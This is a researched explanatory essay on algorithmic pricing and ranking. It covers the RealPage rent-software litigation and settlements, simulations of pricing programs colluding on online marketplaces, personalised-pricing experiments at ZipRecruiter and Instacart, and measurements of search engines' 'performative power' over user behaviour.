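*The Myth Of Computerized Price Fixing In Rental Housing*, published by the landlords' trade group AAMD, argues that pricing software recommends lower rents when flats stay empty. Evidence from the recession supports this. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that in Seattle in 2009, better forecasting lowered users' rents by more than coordination raised them. By 2019, far more landlords there used the software, and forecasting and coordination both pushed rents up.

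In a 2026 model by the economist Luke Froeb, the legal scholar Daniel Sokol and the mathematician Steven Tschantz, sharing occupancy data lowers average rents. *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, by Doane, Froeb and colleagues, explains that landlords who can't see each other's vacancies set rents to suit average conditions. With shared data, each landlord raises its rent when competitors are full and cuts it when they have empty flats. Competitors respond in the same way, which brings average rents down. Better forecasts also give landlords less reason to hold a flat empty in the hope of finding a tenant who will pay more.

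Doane and colleagues add that landlords gain little from coordination when buildings are nearly full. Suppose both blocks in the example are full at £1,000. If the first owner raises the rent to £1,100, six tenants leave the area, but the five who would have moved next door find no vacancies. If those five stay, the owner earns £103,400 instead of £100,000 and doesn't need the other owner's cooperation.

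They think this explains why the estimated effect of RealPage's software, about 1.5 per cent of rent, is much smaller than typical cartel overcharges. But average US occupancy was 94.3 per cent in February 2026. The blocks in the table start at almost exactly that occupancy, and the second has room for all five tenants.

The model shows that shared data could lower rents, but only if landlords use it to compete, and whether they do is disputed. Calder-Wang and Kim found higher rents and more vacancies where more neighbours used the same software, which is hard to reconcile with the model. Froeb and Tschantz disclose that they have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues are trying to separate the effects of shared information from those of collusion in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (2026).

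### The Justice Department's case and settlement

The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers to the case in January 2025. The plaintiffs alleged that landlords had unlawfully agreed to share confidential data through RealPage's software and to use it knowing it would align their pricing. They also alleged that landlords had discussed pricing strategies at meetings RealPage held for its users. Separately, they accused RealPage of monopolising the market for rent-setting software.

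The department and RealPage proposed a settlement in November 2025. Its main terms are as follows.

| Subject | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|
| Data for recommending a rent | Only the landlord's own confidential data and public data, with narrow exceptions |
| Data for training models | Confidential data must be at least 12 months old and not from a current lease |
| Geography | Current models can't use areas smaller than a state; new ones can't use areas smaller than the country |
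| Accepting recommendations | No requirement or reward for accepting; landlords control the auto-accept settings |
| Floor and ceiling | Rents can fall below the floor by the same percentage as they can exceed the ceiling; the landlord sets that percentage |
| Occupancy targets | RealPage can't artificially reduce the number of flats a landlord aims to let |
| Contact between landlords | No new surveys of competitors' confidential data; no discussion of pricing strategies at RealPage's meetings |
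| Oversight | An outside monitor for three years, which the department can extend by 18 months; access to the source code |

The judgment lasts seven years, but the department can end it after four. It contains no financial penalty or finding of wrongdoing, as Baker McKenzie's *United States DOJ settles RealPage case* (2025) notes.

Doane and colleagues object that the settlement bans the recent, local data that intensifies competition in their model. A group that favours tougher enforcement also criticised the government, which told the court that the deal fully resolved the problem (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*).

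The terms should stop the software from using a competitor's latest leases to set Ruth's rent, and they remove a rule that favoured increases. But competing landlords can still use rent recommendations from the same program, and none of the terms in the department's summary specifies whose profit the program should maximise. If rents were too high because the software underestimated how many tenants would leave, using older data might not correct the error.

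A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. North Carolina's own case remained active, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

In October a court in Tennessee gave final approval to about $360 million in settlements with renters (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). The settlements cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing, according to the official settlement website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*).

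### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Each landlord has a contract with RealPage, but to prove a price-fixing conspiracy organised through the software, a plaintiff must also show an agreement among the landlords. That agreement could be to use the program, to follow its recommendations, or both.

The plaintiffs in the Cendyn case alleged that Las Vegas casino hotels had used the company's pricing software to inflate room rates. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal, as Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms* explains. The court held that hotels could independently choose the same software, even if each knew that its competitors had chosen it too. Cendyn's licence didn't require hotels to accept its prices, and the plaintiffs hadn't alleged that the software used competitors'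 confidential data in its recommendations.

Yardi, which sells competing rent-setting software, won in a California state court on different grounds. The plaintiffs said its program pooled landlords' data to recommend rents. *Algorithmic Collusion* (Schaeffer, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court accepted evidence from the source code that the program couldn't pool data this way. By January 2026, Yardi was relying on the same evidence in a related federal case.

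Plaintiffs often argue that no company would hand over confidential data unless it knew its competitors were doing the same. Harrington finds this unconvincing, because a landlord could benefit from a supplier's pricing skills even if no competitor used that supplier. He also thinks a landlord probably couldn't work out competitors' data from a recommended rent. By his test, Calder-Wang and Kim's finding that rents rose with adoption is more useful evidence.

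Courts have also considered whether landlords still made their own decisions. In May 2026 a federal judge let New Jersey pursue competition claims against RealPage and most of the landlords it had sued. The state alleged that these landlords had largely handed their pricing decisions to RealPage (Koenig, 2026, *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims*). An 80 to 90 per cent acceptance rate fits that allegation, but each landlord could have handed over its decisions independently.

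### New laws in California and New York

McQuade (2025) argues in the Iowa Law Review that existing competition law doesn't deal adequately with arrangements like RealPage's. Several states have changed their laws.

California's amended Cartwright Act, in force since 1 January 2026, covers any method that two or more people use to recommend or influence prices with competitors' data. It applies to every industry and to public as well as confidential data. Plaintiffs must still plausibly allege a conspiracy, but they no longer have to allege facts that rule out independent decisions, so it is harder for a landlord to get a case dismissed by arguing that it chose the software on its own.

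New York's law, which took effect on 15 December 2025, bars landlords from setting rents with algorithms that analyse information from multiple landlords, even if that information is public. RealPage sued, arguing, as the social media companies did in California, that the law violates the First Amendment. By late January 2026 a federal court had suspended enforcement against RealPage and its customers while it considered whether to block the law for longer.

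If New York's law survives, a defence like the one that succeeded in Cendyn would help landlords there much less. But the law also bars programs that use other landlords' data only to improve their forecasts, including any that would lower rents in a recession. Connecticut's law is narrower and lets landlords' software use competitors' public data.

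## Online shops that rank products and set prices for each customer

An online marketplace such as Amazon decides the order in which shoppers see competing products and takes a commission on each sale. Its ranking therefore affects what people buy and which prices are profitable for sellers. Some shops can also show two customers different prices for the same item at the same time.

### How position affects sales

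Most Amazon search pages list 60 products. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) cites a study by Farronato and colleagues in which the median shopper considered 15 products and 23.3 per cent considered one in the middle of the page. Suppose 1,000 people search for kettles, and 4 per cent of those who consider a particular kettle buy it. If it is at the top of the page and everyone considers it, it sells 40. If it is in the middle, 233 people consider it and it sells about 9, even though its price and shoppers' tastes are the same.

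Real sales figures are harder to interpret, because shops move products that sell well up the page. To separate cause from effect, Zhao and Berman tracked daily changes in rank and sales. They used each product's unpaid rank from the previous day, which Amazon had set before it could know the current day's demand. They estimated that people gave up sooner when shopping for office products or tools than for clothing or pet supplies. In *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition*, Xu, Lee and Tan (2023) studied hotel searches on Expedia and estimated that examining a hotel took more effort the further down the list it appeared.

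Both estimates depend on a model of how people search. A shop could measure the effect more directly by shuffling the list at random for some visitors. The estimates also don't show that a high position makes people willing to pay more for a product, since the position may only lead them to consider it.

### Ranking for revenue

Suppose two sellers offer similar kettles, one at £40 and the other at £30. For every 100 shoppers who see each kettle, 10 buy the £40 one, which brings in £400, and 12 buy the £30 one, which brings in £360. A marketplace that ranks by expected revenue puts the £40 kettle first, although ranking by value to shoppers would put the £30 kettle first.

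Xu and colleagues simulated how sellers' pricing programs respond to such rankings. Three sellers set prices with Q-learning, the trial-and-error method used in Calvano and colleagues' experiments. The marketplace showed each shopper two of the three products, and the simulated shoppers followed a model fitted to the Expedia data. The table gives averages from the end of 50 runs, in the model's units.

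| What the ranking maximised | Price | Revenue | Value to shoppers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2.38 | 0.258 | 0.375 |
| Nothing (random display) | 1.66 | 0.216 | 0.477 |
| Value to shoppers | 0.91 | 0.117 | 0.651 |

Compared with random display, ranking for revenue raised prices by 43 per cent and ranking for shoppers lowered them by 45 per cent. In the bakery example, a seller avoids cutting its price because its rival will retaliate. When the marketplace ranks for revenue, a seller that departs from the high price loses its place even if no rival reacts, because the marketplace earns less from showing its product and shows the other two instead.

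A marketplace that earns commission has a reason to prefer the first row of the table, where revenue is more than twice as high as in the last. In the Foster School of Business' *When AI Algorithms Conspire*, Xu said that platforms sometimes also consider shoppers' welfare to keep shoppers from going elsewhere. When the researchers combined revenue and shopper welfare as aims, prices changed steadily with the weight given to each.

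Showing more products didn't always help shoppers. When the ranking was designed to serve them, the value they received rose from 0.55 to 0.65 when the page showed two products instead of one, then fell to 0.61 when it showed all three. The marketplace can't drop an expensive seller from a page that includes every seller, so the average price rose from 0.91 to 1.31. Showing more products did help when they differed only in price.

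The simulation had only three sellers, and under revenue ranking their prices ended close to 2.59, the highest price the programs could choose. The results are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

### Paying for a place on the page

In Xu and colleagues' model, sellers choose only a price. Sellers on Amazon also bid for places marked "Sponsored", most of them near the top, and pay each time someone clicks. Zhao and Berman simulated two sellers whose Q-learning programs chose both a price and a bid. Some shoppers considered only the sponsored product, and the rest considered both products.

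Suppose two sellers each need two clicks to make a sale. If both bid £2 a click, advertising adds £4 to the cost of a sale from the sponsored place. If both bid 10p, each still wins the place about half the time, but advertising adds only 20p. Each seller then makes more on every extra sale, so it can increase its profit by charging less and selling more. The sellers are still colluding, but the marketplace loses advertising income as a result.

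Whether the programs raise prices depends on how many shoppers compare products. When all shoppers considered both products, the programs settled on a price of about 1.70, above the competitive price of 1.47. When enough shoppers looked only at the sponsored product, the programs charged less than competing sellers would. If no shopper looks beyond the sponsored product, sellers never compete on price for the same shopper, so collusion can only reduce their spending on advertising. Zhao and Berman proved that beyond a certain share of such shoppers, even two sellers who colluded perfectly would charge less than two who competed. In these conditions, the marketplace could gain as well, because commission on the extra sales outweighed the lost advertising income.

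Zhao and Berman looked for the same pattern in 2,382 popular Amazon searches, which they repeated every three hours between April 2024 and April 2025. More algorithmic pricing went with higher prices in markets where shoppers considered many products, and with lower prices where they considered few. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, presents this as an effect of the algorithms, but Zhao and Berman call their evidence correlational. They also had to infer which sellers used algorithms. They counted a seller as using one if its price tended to move with the market average, which could also happen when costs change for every seller.

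The two simulations reach different results mainly because sellers gain visibility in different ways. In Xu and colleagues' model, a seller's price affects whether shoppers see its product, so a ranking that maximises revenue can reward high prices. In Zhao and Berman's main model, sellers buy the top place and the marketplace orders the unpaid listings at random, so a high price brings no extra visibility. Zhao and Berman also compare algorithms with fully competitive sellers, whereas Xu and colleagues compare different rankings, with algorithms setting the prices in every case. Amazon ranks its unpaid listings partly by past sales and ratings and auctions the sponsored places, so both effects could operate there at once.

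### A different price for each customer

In these models, everyone who sees a product sees the same price. With personalised pricing, the shop estimates how each customer would respond to different prices. Suppose a lamp costs a shop £20, and the shop has made the estimates below for Ruth and her neighbour Tom.

| Price | Chance Ruth buys | Profit from Ruth | Chance Tom buys | Profit from Tom | Total profit |
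|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £30 | 90% | £9 | 80% | £8 | £17 |
| £40 | 80% | £16 | 35% | £7 | £23 |
| £50 | 60% | £18 | 10% | £3 | £21 |

If the shop has to charge one price, it chooses £40 and expects to earn £23. If it can charge each customer a different price, it asks Ruth for £50 and Tom for £30, and expects to earn £26. Tom pays £10 less and is more than twice as likely to buy the lamp. Ruth pays £10 more or goes without. The shop has changed only the prices, not what either of them wants. Ruth could avoid the higher price if a rival sold the same lamp for £40 and she thought to check.

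### The ZipRecruiter experiments

Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, tested personalised prices at ZipRecruiter, a website that charges employers a monthly fee for access to job candidates. The customers in the study were typically businesses with fewer than 50 employees. In August and September 2015, ZipRecruiter quoted 7,867 prospective customers one of ten monthly prices between $19 and $399, chosen at random. Charging $199 instead of the usual $99 reduced sign-ups by only a quarter.

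Dubé and Misra used the results to estimate how different kinds of business respond to price. They relied on details customers had given when registering, such as their state, the type of job and the benefits they offered employees. Serving an extra customer cost ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so revenue was close to profit.

| Pricing | Monthly price | Predicted revenue per prospective customer |
|---|---|---|
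| Usual price | $99 | $25.09 |
| Best single price | $327 | $39.01 |
| Personalised, capped at $499 | $126 to $499 | $42.21 |
| Personalised, no cap | $126 to $6,292 | $46.57 |

Without a cap, personalised prices raised predicted profit by 19 per cent over the best single price. About 63 per cent of customers would pay less than $327, and these tended to be smaller firms with fewer employee benefits. But the other customers lost more than this group gained, so consumer surplus, the difference between what customers are willing to pay and what they actually pay, fell by 25 per cent. The fall was about $24 per prospective customer, roughly three times the gain in profit. With the cap, which reflected the most that ZipRecruiter's managers were likely to consider charging, surplus fell by about $2 and profit rose by about $3.

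The 63 per cent figure comes from comparing personalised prices with a price that ZipRecruiter never charged. Every personalised price in the table is above the old price of $99. The company soon adopted $249 for everyone. The median uncapped personalised price was $277, so fewer than half of customers would have paid less than $249 under uncapped personalised pricing. Whether personalised pricing helps most customers therefore depends on what the company would otherwise charge.

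That autumn, Dubé and Misra ran a second experiment, in which they randomly assigned new customers to a price of $99, a price of $249 or a personalised price of up to $499. Average revenue per prospective customer was $22.57, $37.79 and $41.59 respectively. Personalised prices earned 10 per cent more than the $249 price, but chance could explain the difference (P = 0.069). All three averages were fairly close to the model's predictions, which makes the gain more believable.

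### The Instacart price tests

Shoppers rarely see one another's screens, so they have little chance of noticing that their prices differ. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes how the advocacy group worked with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union to compare shoppers' prices at Instacart, an American grocery delivery company. In September 2025, volunteers put the same items from the same shop into their baskets at the same time and sent in screenshots. Most took part by video call, and one group sat together in a conference room. Of the 437 people who sent in prices, 193 had data complete enough to analyse.

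Almost three-quarters of the items appeared at more than one price. A dozen eggs at a Safeway in Washington, D.C. was listed at five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. Among items whose prices varied, the gap between the lowest and highest price averaged 13 per cent and reached 23 per cent. Prices for whole baskets differed by about 7 per cent on average. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same basket cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93.

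Groundwork Collaborative calculated that a 7 per cent price difference could amount to about $1,200 a year for a family of four. That is roughly the gap between a family that always gets the highest prices and one that always gets the lowest. If Instacart kept reassigning shoppers at random, much of the difference would even out over a year.

Prices can vary for several reasons, and only some involve data about the customer.

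| Kind of pricing | What decides the price | What two people shopping at the same moment see |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic pricing | Demand, stock or time of day | The same price |
| Random price test | Chance | Different prices, unrelated to who they are |
| Personalised pricing | Data about the customer | Different prices, related to who they are |

Because the volunteers shopped at the same time, changes in demand can't explain the price differences they saw. The researchers also compared prices by age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart, and found only small differences that were not statistically significant. That fits Instacart's account. The company described the tests as "limited, short-term, and randomized" and denied using personal data to set item prices online (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). Kundu, in *Instacart says it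 doesn't manipulate prices using AI*, wrote that prices varied with customers' profiles, but the investigation did not find this. Still, 193 people across five tests are too few to rule out small differences, and a survey of basic characteristics could miss pricing based on, for example, past purchases.

A random price test can also be the first step towards personalised pricing, as it was at ZipRecruiter. A shop can use the results to find a better price to charge everyone or to learn which customers will pay more. According to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025), Instacart's tests were meant to help retailers learn what customers would pay. Instacart claimed that its pricing software, Eversight, could raise a grocery shop's sales by 1 to 3 per cent, and assured retailers that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment." It also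 advertised offers targeted at new customers or at people close to a competing shop. With such offers, customers can pay different amounts even if the listed price is the same for everyone.

Instacart ended the tests on 22 December 2025, admitting that they had "missed the mark for some customers", according to FoodNavigator's *Feds threaten prosecution over undisclosed digital surveillance pricing* (2026). Reassurance about personal data would not have satisfied everyone, since in the investigators' survey that September, 72 per cent of people who had used Instacart in the past year said it should not charge users different prices for any reason.

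### Disclosure rules and federal inquiries

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act requires companies to state clearly when personal data affects their prices. Some of Instacart's pages carried the required notice that prices were "set by an algorithm using your personal data". The company added that some prices and fees might vary in random tests, that it used information such as delivery addresses to calculate fees, and that it offered some personalised incentives. Newsmax's *N.Y. AG Demands Instacart Hand Over Price Test Info* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Letitia James, said in January that these notices might not be clear enough and demanded details of the tests. A shopper who reads such a notice still can't tell whether she is paying more than other customers, or why.

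The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, began studying personalised pricing in July 2024, when it required information from eight companies that supplied pricing tools to other businesses. In January 2025 its staff published early findings that companies could use a wide range of personal data to set individual prices. TechSpot reports that they could, for example, charge more to people who seemed unfamiliar with a market, such as new parents and first-time car buyers. The findings do not show how many shoppers paid more as a result.

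The FTC had not released a full report by August 2026. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, had opposed publishing the early findings, and after becoming chair he closed a public consultation on the subject more than two months early, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

On 19 August 2026, under Ferguson, the agency asked for comments on a proposed statement of how it would enforce existing law against personalised pricing, as another law firm, Alston & Bird, explains. In October it ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Uber, Delta and Walmart, to explain within 45 days how they set prices. The orders are part of a study and contain no accusations of lawbreaking. Unlike the 2024 orders, they went to companies that sell directly to the public, so the replies could show how common personalised prices are.

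Some legislators want to go beyond disclosure. The One Fair Price Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate, would stop companies from using personal data to set individual prices, and Consumer Reports lists eight states that considered bans in 2026. In the lamp example, a ban would save Ruth £10 and cost Tom £10. In Dubé and Misra's simulations, restricting only some kinds of data sometimes left customers as a group worse off than personalised pricing with all the data, though every version of personalised pricing left them worse off than the best single price.

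## Comparing the cases: how much can one algorithm change what a population does?

When a shop lists a kettle first because it predicts that people will want it, the kettle's position leads more people to buy it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Every ranking and pricing algorithm in the ten cases makes performative predictions.

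Some performative predictions cause the outcome they predict, as the kettle's does, and others prevent it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a traffic app that forecasts a quiet road, which attracts drivers and makes the road busy. Such an app can still publish a correct forecast. Suppose 60 cars a minute arrive if it predicts 20, and 20 arrive if it predicts 60. If the number of arrivals changes smoothly with the forecast, some forecast in between, perhaps 40, will be correct.

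An accurate forecast is therefore weak evidence that the system models people well, because the system may have steered them towards more predictable behaviour, as the simulated recommenders did.

### Measuring the power to steer

A company's power to steer people depends partly on its reach. A traffic app with millions of drivers can fill a road, and one with a few hundred can't. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turned this into a measure. Performative power is how much an algorithm's operator can change a population's behaviour by changing the algorithm:

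P = largest value, over all changes f, of (1/N) × Σ E[ d( z(u), z_f(u) ) ]

The sum runs over N people. For each person u, z(u) is what they do now, and z_f(u) is what they would do if the company made change f. d is the distance between the two, and E averages over chance. An investigator has to choose the people, the behaviour and the changes to consider, but doesn't need to know what the algorithm maximises, which is useful when a company keeps its weights secret.

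The formula averages the size of each person's change, so opposite changes don't cancel out. If a new ranking leads Ruth to watch ten more minutes of political video and her neighbour Tom to watch ten fewer, the average effect is zero but the performative power is at least ten minutes. An experiment can't observe the same person under both rankings, so it reports average effects, which give only a minimum for performative power.

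### Two umbrellas in an invented shop

Suppose 1,000 people search a shop for umbrellas, and each buys at most one. The shop usually lists a black umbrella first and a green one second. It then tries swapping them.

| What people buy | Black listed first | Green listed first | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black umbrella | 300 | 180 | −120 |
| Green umbrella | 100 | 210 | +110 |
| Neither | 600 | 610 | +10 |

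If we measure whether someone buys the black umbrella, the swap changes that by 120/1,000, so P is at least 0.12. If the shop could also hide the black umbrella, doing so would eliminate all 300 of its sales, and P would be at least 0.30. P therefore depends on which changes the investigator allows.

None of this shows that the swap hurts anyone, because the green umbrella may be better. Hardt and colleagues treat power and harm as separate, and say that inferring harm from power takes further argument.

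Existing studies of how position affects clicks can supply actual minimums for how much an algorithm can change what people do. For example, Hardt and colleagues used an estimate by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam that moving a search advertisement from second place to first adds 0.48 clicks per 100 appearances, a 21 per cent gain on the about 2.3 clicks it gets in second place.

### Rearranging Google's results

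Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured performative power directly in web search. They recruited 85 people, personally or by email, who installed a browser extension and searched as usual between September 2023 and January 2024. At each search, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds, then showed the results in a randomly chosen arrangement. It recorded 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 were usable, almost all on Google.

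| Change on Google | Effect on clicks |
|---|---|
| First and second results swapped | First result falls from 43% to 24% |
| First and third results swapped | First result falls by 27 percentage points |
| Second and third results swapped | Second result loses 39% of its clicks |

Swapping the top two results reduced the first result's clicks by about 44 per cent, and performative power was at least 0.19. Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. A search engine that judged its ranking by clicks alone could therefore find support for several different orders. Google's order wasn't arbitrary, though, because the result it ranked first got more clicks at the top than the other results did when they were moved there.

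The sample was small and not representative, but random assignment within each person's searches makes the comparison fair for these people. The extension logged clicks, so the percentages seem to describe only searches that led to one. If a worse order made people give up without clicking, the experiment would not detect this. The effect appeared larger on Bing, but that test included only about 600 searches.

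The researchers modelled the experiment on a competition case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for favouring Google's own comparison shopping service, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Google had moved rivals down the page and displayed its own shopping boxes prominently. When the researchers combined a one-place demotion with boxes and advertisements, the first result lost 66 per cent of its clicks.

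They then considered a hypothetical rival that gets 80 per cent of its visitors from Google, 70 per cent of them while it ranks first or second. Allowing for a somewhat smaller effect in second place, Google could redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30 per cent, of the rival's traffic. The 66 per cent figure is less reliable than the others because it comes from the 3.2 per cent of clicks on pages with a shopping box, roughly 1,450 clicks divided among seven arrangements.

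A larger experiment in early 2026 tested AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above some results. Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen hid the summaries from a randomly chosen group of 1,065 desktop Chrome users for two weeks. PPC Land reports that when a summary appeared, clicks on unpaid results fell by 39.8 per cent and searches that ended without a click rose by 34.5 per cent. Clicks on advertisements and people's experience of searching did not change.

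*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), an earlier comparison without random assignment, found that users clicked a result on 8 per cent of pages with a summary and 15 per cent of pages without one, a slightly larger relative gap of 47 per cent. Google may show summaries mostly for questions that a sentence can answer, which would exaggerate their effect in this comparison.

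### What trials on individuals miss

Only about a thousand people took part in the AI Overviews experiment, too few for any website to lose a noticeable number of visitors. If every website loses two-fifths of its clicks, some may stop publishing, and both the search results and the summaries may get worse. The Indian School of Business' *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* raises this possibility, but a two-week trial on individuals can't show whether it would happen.

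Researchers who apply a result from individuals to a population have to assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's behaviour. That assumption is reasonable for web search, where users don't see what others click, but much less so for feeds and prices.

Suppose that 8 in 100 posts people see are hostile when nobody's feed is ranked, and that ranking by engagement raises this to 12. Writers notice what spreads and produce 50% more hostile posts, so a chronological feed now contains 12 per 100 and a ranked one 18. A trial comparing the two feeds would show a difference of 6, but ranking has added 10 to the ranked feed, because the chronological group also sees the extra hostile posts that writers produced in response to ranking.

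What people do also depends on what their friends' feeds show. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026), a theoretical paper, points out that changing who sees a post changes what people believe about the world and about one another. Suppose Ruth would join a protest against closing the high street only if she expected a crowd. If everyone's feed shows the neighbours who are keenest to protest, everyone expects a crowd, and one turns up. If a trial changes only Ruth's feed, she goes because she expects a crowd, but her neighbours stay at home.

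The clearest real example is German petrol prices. In markets with two stations, margins rose only when both used pricing software, so a trial that gave the software to one station in each market would have found no rise. Similarly, a landlord loses more tenants by raising rents alone than when other landlords raise theirs too, so an experiment by one landlord would underestimate the profit from a general rent rise.

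In all these examples, other people's responses reinforce the algorithm's effect, so a trial on individuals underestimates it. But a trial overestimates the effect when other people's responses offset it. For example, a traffic app that sends a hundred drivers down a quiet road may save them ten minutes each, but the saving disappears if it sends everyone that way. ZipRecruiter's personalised prices might also have earned less if competitors had responded by cutting their own prices.

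For feeds ranked by engagement, underestimation seems more likely, because publishers and political parties told Facebook that they had adapted to what the ranking rewarded. The size of the error is unknown. For feeds re-ranked to reduce hostility, the direction of the error is also unclear, because nobody knows how writers would respond.

Researchers could avoid much of the problem by assigning whole towns or networks of friends to one ranking or another. But with 50 towns instead of 50,000 separate people, chance differences between towns could hide a modest effect. Such a trial would probably also need a platform's help, and *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) notes that platforms routinely run experiments but seldom open them to academics.

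### Small effects on many people

Suppose 10 million people vote in an election and 4 million of them use a feed that persuades 0.5 per cent of its users, on balance, to switch from one candidate to the other. That is 20,000 people. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 40,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points. The feed changes who wins only if the candidate it helps would otherwise have lost by less than that.

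To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size, a trial would need about 157,000 people in each group, or considerably fewer if researchers knew how participants had voted before. A trial that finds no effect may therefore not rule out one large enough to decide a close election. The 0.5 per cent is only an illustration, because none of the feed experiments established a change in votes.

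A small rent increase can matter without a close contest, because each tenant's extra payment adds to the total regardless of what others pay. Coordination through RealPage's software cost tenants an estimated $25 a month. Few would sue alone over that amount, but across 4.2 million homes it adds up to about $1.26 billion a year.

Multiplying by a large population can also mislead, because it multiplies the error too, so the total is no more certain than the figure it came from. For example, if the $25 could plausibly have been anything from −$5 to $55 (an invented range), the total would lie between a saving of $0.25 billion and a cost of $2.8 billion.

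Some effects can't sensibly be added up across people. The longest re-ranking trial narrowed the gap in warmth between parties by an estimated 1.5 degrees. Multiplying that by 200 million people gives a meaningless total of 300 million degrees. A slight warming in everyone might not change what anyone does, while the same total concentrated in a few thousand people close to violence could matter a great deal.

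### The cases side by side

The table separates the Facebook and X experiments, because they had different results.

| Case | Objective | What the algorithm controls | Who adapts | What changed | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's 2018 ranking | "Meaningful" interactions | Order of posts | Publishers and parties, by their own account | Exposure to angry and false posts | Good for exposure; weak for politics |
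| Twitter's ranking in 2023 | Predicted reactions, especially replies | Choice and order of posts | Not tested | Exposure to anger and hostility | Strong for those users and that month |
| Simulated recommenders | Clicks or engagement, often over many steps | Items shown | Simulated users | Simulated tastes | Strong for what systems can learn; none for real tastes |
| YouTube | Viewing time, among other signals | Videos offered next | Viewers; creators not tested | Choice of videos; opinions very little | Good against a general pull to extremes; weak for heavy viewers |
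| Facebook and Instagram, ranking off | Engagement, against no ranking | Choice and order of posts | Only the participants | Exposure and time spent; no detectable change in attitudes | Strong for three months in 2020 |
| X, ranking on | Engagement, against no ranking | Choice and order of posts | Users, who followed new accounts | Some opinions, but not affective polarisation | Moderate; size uncertain |
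| Re-ranked feeds | Less hostile or more constructive posts | Position of posts; some replacements | Only the participants | Feelings towards the other party, slightly | Moderate over ten days; weaker over six months |
| Feeds in court and in law | Engagement and viewing time | Posts, autoplay, notifications | Users, who form habits | More use than people want | Strong for habit in adults; weak for harm to children |
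| Pricing programs that learn | Long-run profit | One seller's price | Rival programs | Prices above the competitive level | Strong in simulations; moderate for German petrol |
| RealPage | Revenue; disputed whether for one landlord or all | Recommended rents | Landlords and tenants | Higher rents and more empty flats | Moderate; cause disputed |
| Online shops | Revenue or profit | Order of products; each customer's price | Sellers and shoppers | What people buy and pay | Good for position and for one company's prices; weak for how common personalised prices are |

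The evidence is generally strongest for outcomes close to what the algorithm directly controls, such as the order of posts. It is weaker for what people do and weaker still for what they think, partly because other influences have more time to act.

### How feeds and prices differ

Harm from a high price can be measured in money. If a shopper pays £1.78 for a loaf that would have cost £1.47, she loses 31p. A court can add her loss to everyone else's and compare the total with the bakers' gain. Hardt and colleagues point out that in a simple market, a higher price is better for the seller and worse for every buyer. Feeds have no comparable measure of harm. A rise in angry posts may be harmful, or it may mean that people have learned of a real injustice.

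Even with this unit, the size of the harm is uncertain because nobody observes the price that competition would have produced. But economists who disagree about how much software adds to rents still agree on what they are trying to measure.

Buyers like Ruth can also see what the loaf costs before they pay, and can go to another shop. She can't see which posts her feed left out or why it ranked one above another. The buyer's advantage is only partial, since Instacart's shoppers saw their own prices but not one another's, and a tenant can't tell whether a rent is competitive. Comparing prices helps little if every landlord nearby uses the same program. In Hardt and colleagues' model, two firms with interchangeable services can have no performative power, but if firms collude, their power adds up to that of a monopoly. Feeds are harder for Ruth to swap than shops, because her friends may all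 be on one of them.

Shops' product rankings influence people by what they show, as feeds do, but their effects appear in sales and prices, as those of pricing algorithms do. *Recommender systems and competitive harm*, a policy brief by Pires et al. (2025), argues that the design of such rankings can harm both buyers and sellers.

A price can change what people buy without changing what they want. When bread costs more, a shopper may buy less of it but like it just as much, so an economist can use the same preferences to judge whether she is worse off after the change. If a feed changes her preferences, the answer may depend on whether the economist uses her earlier preferences or her later ones.
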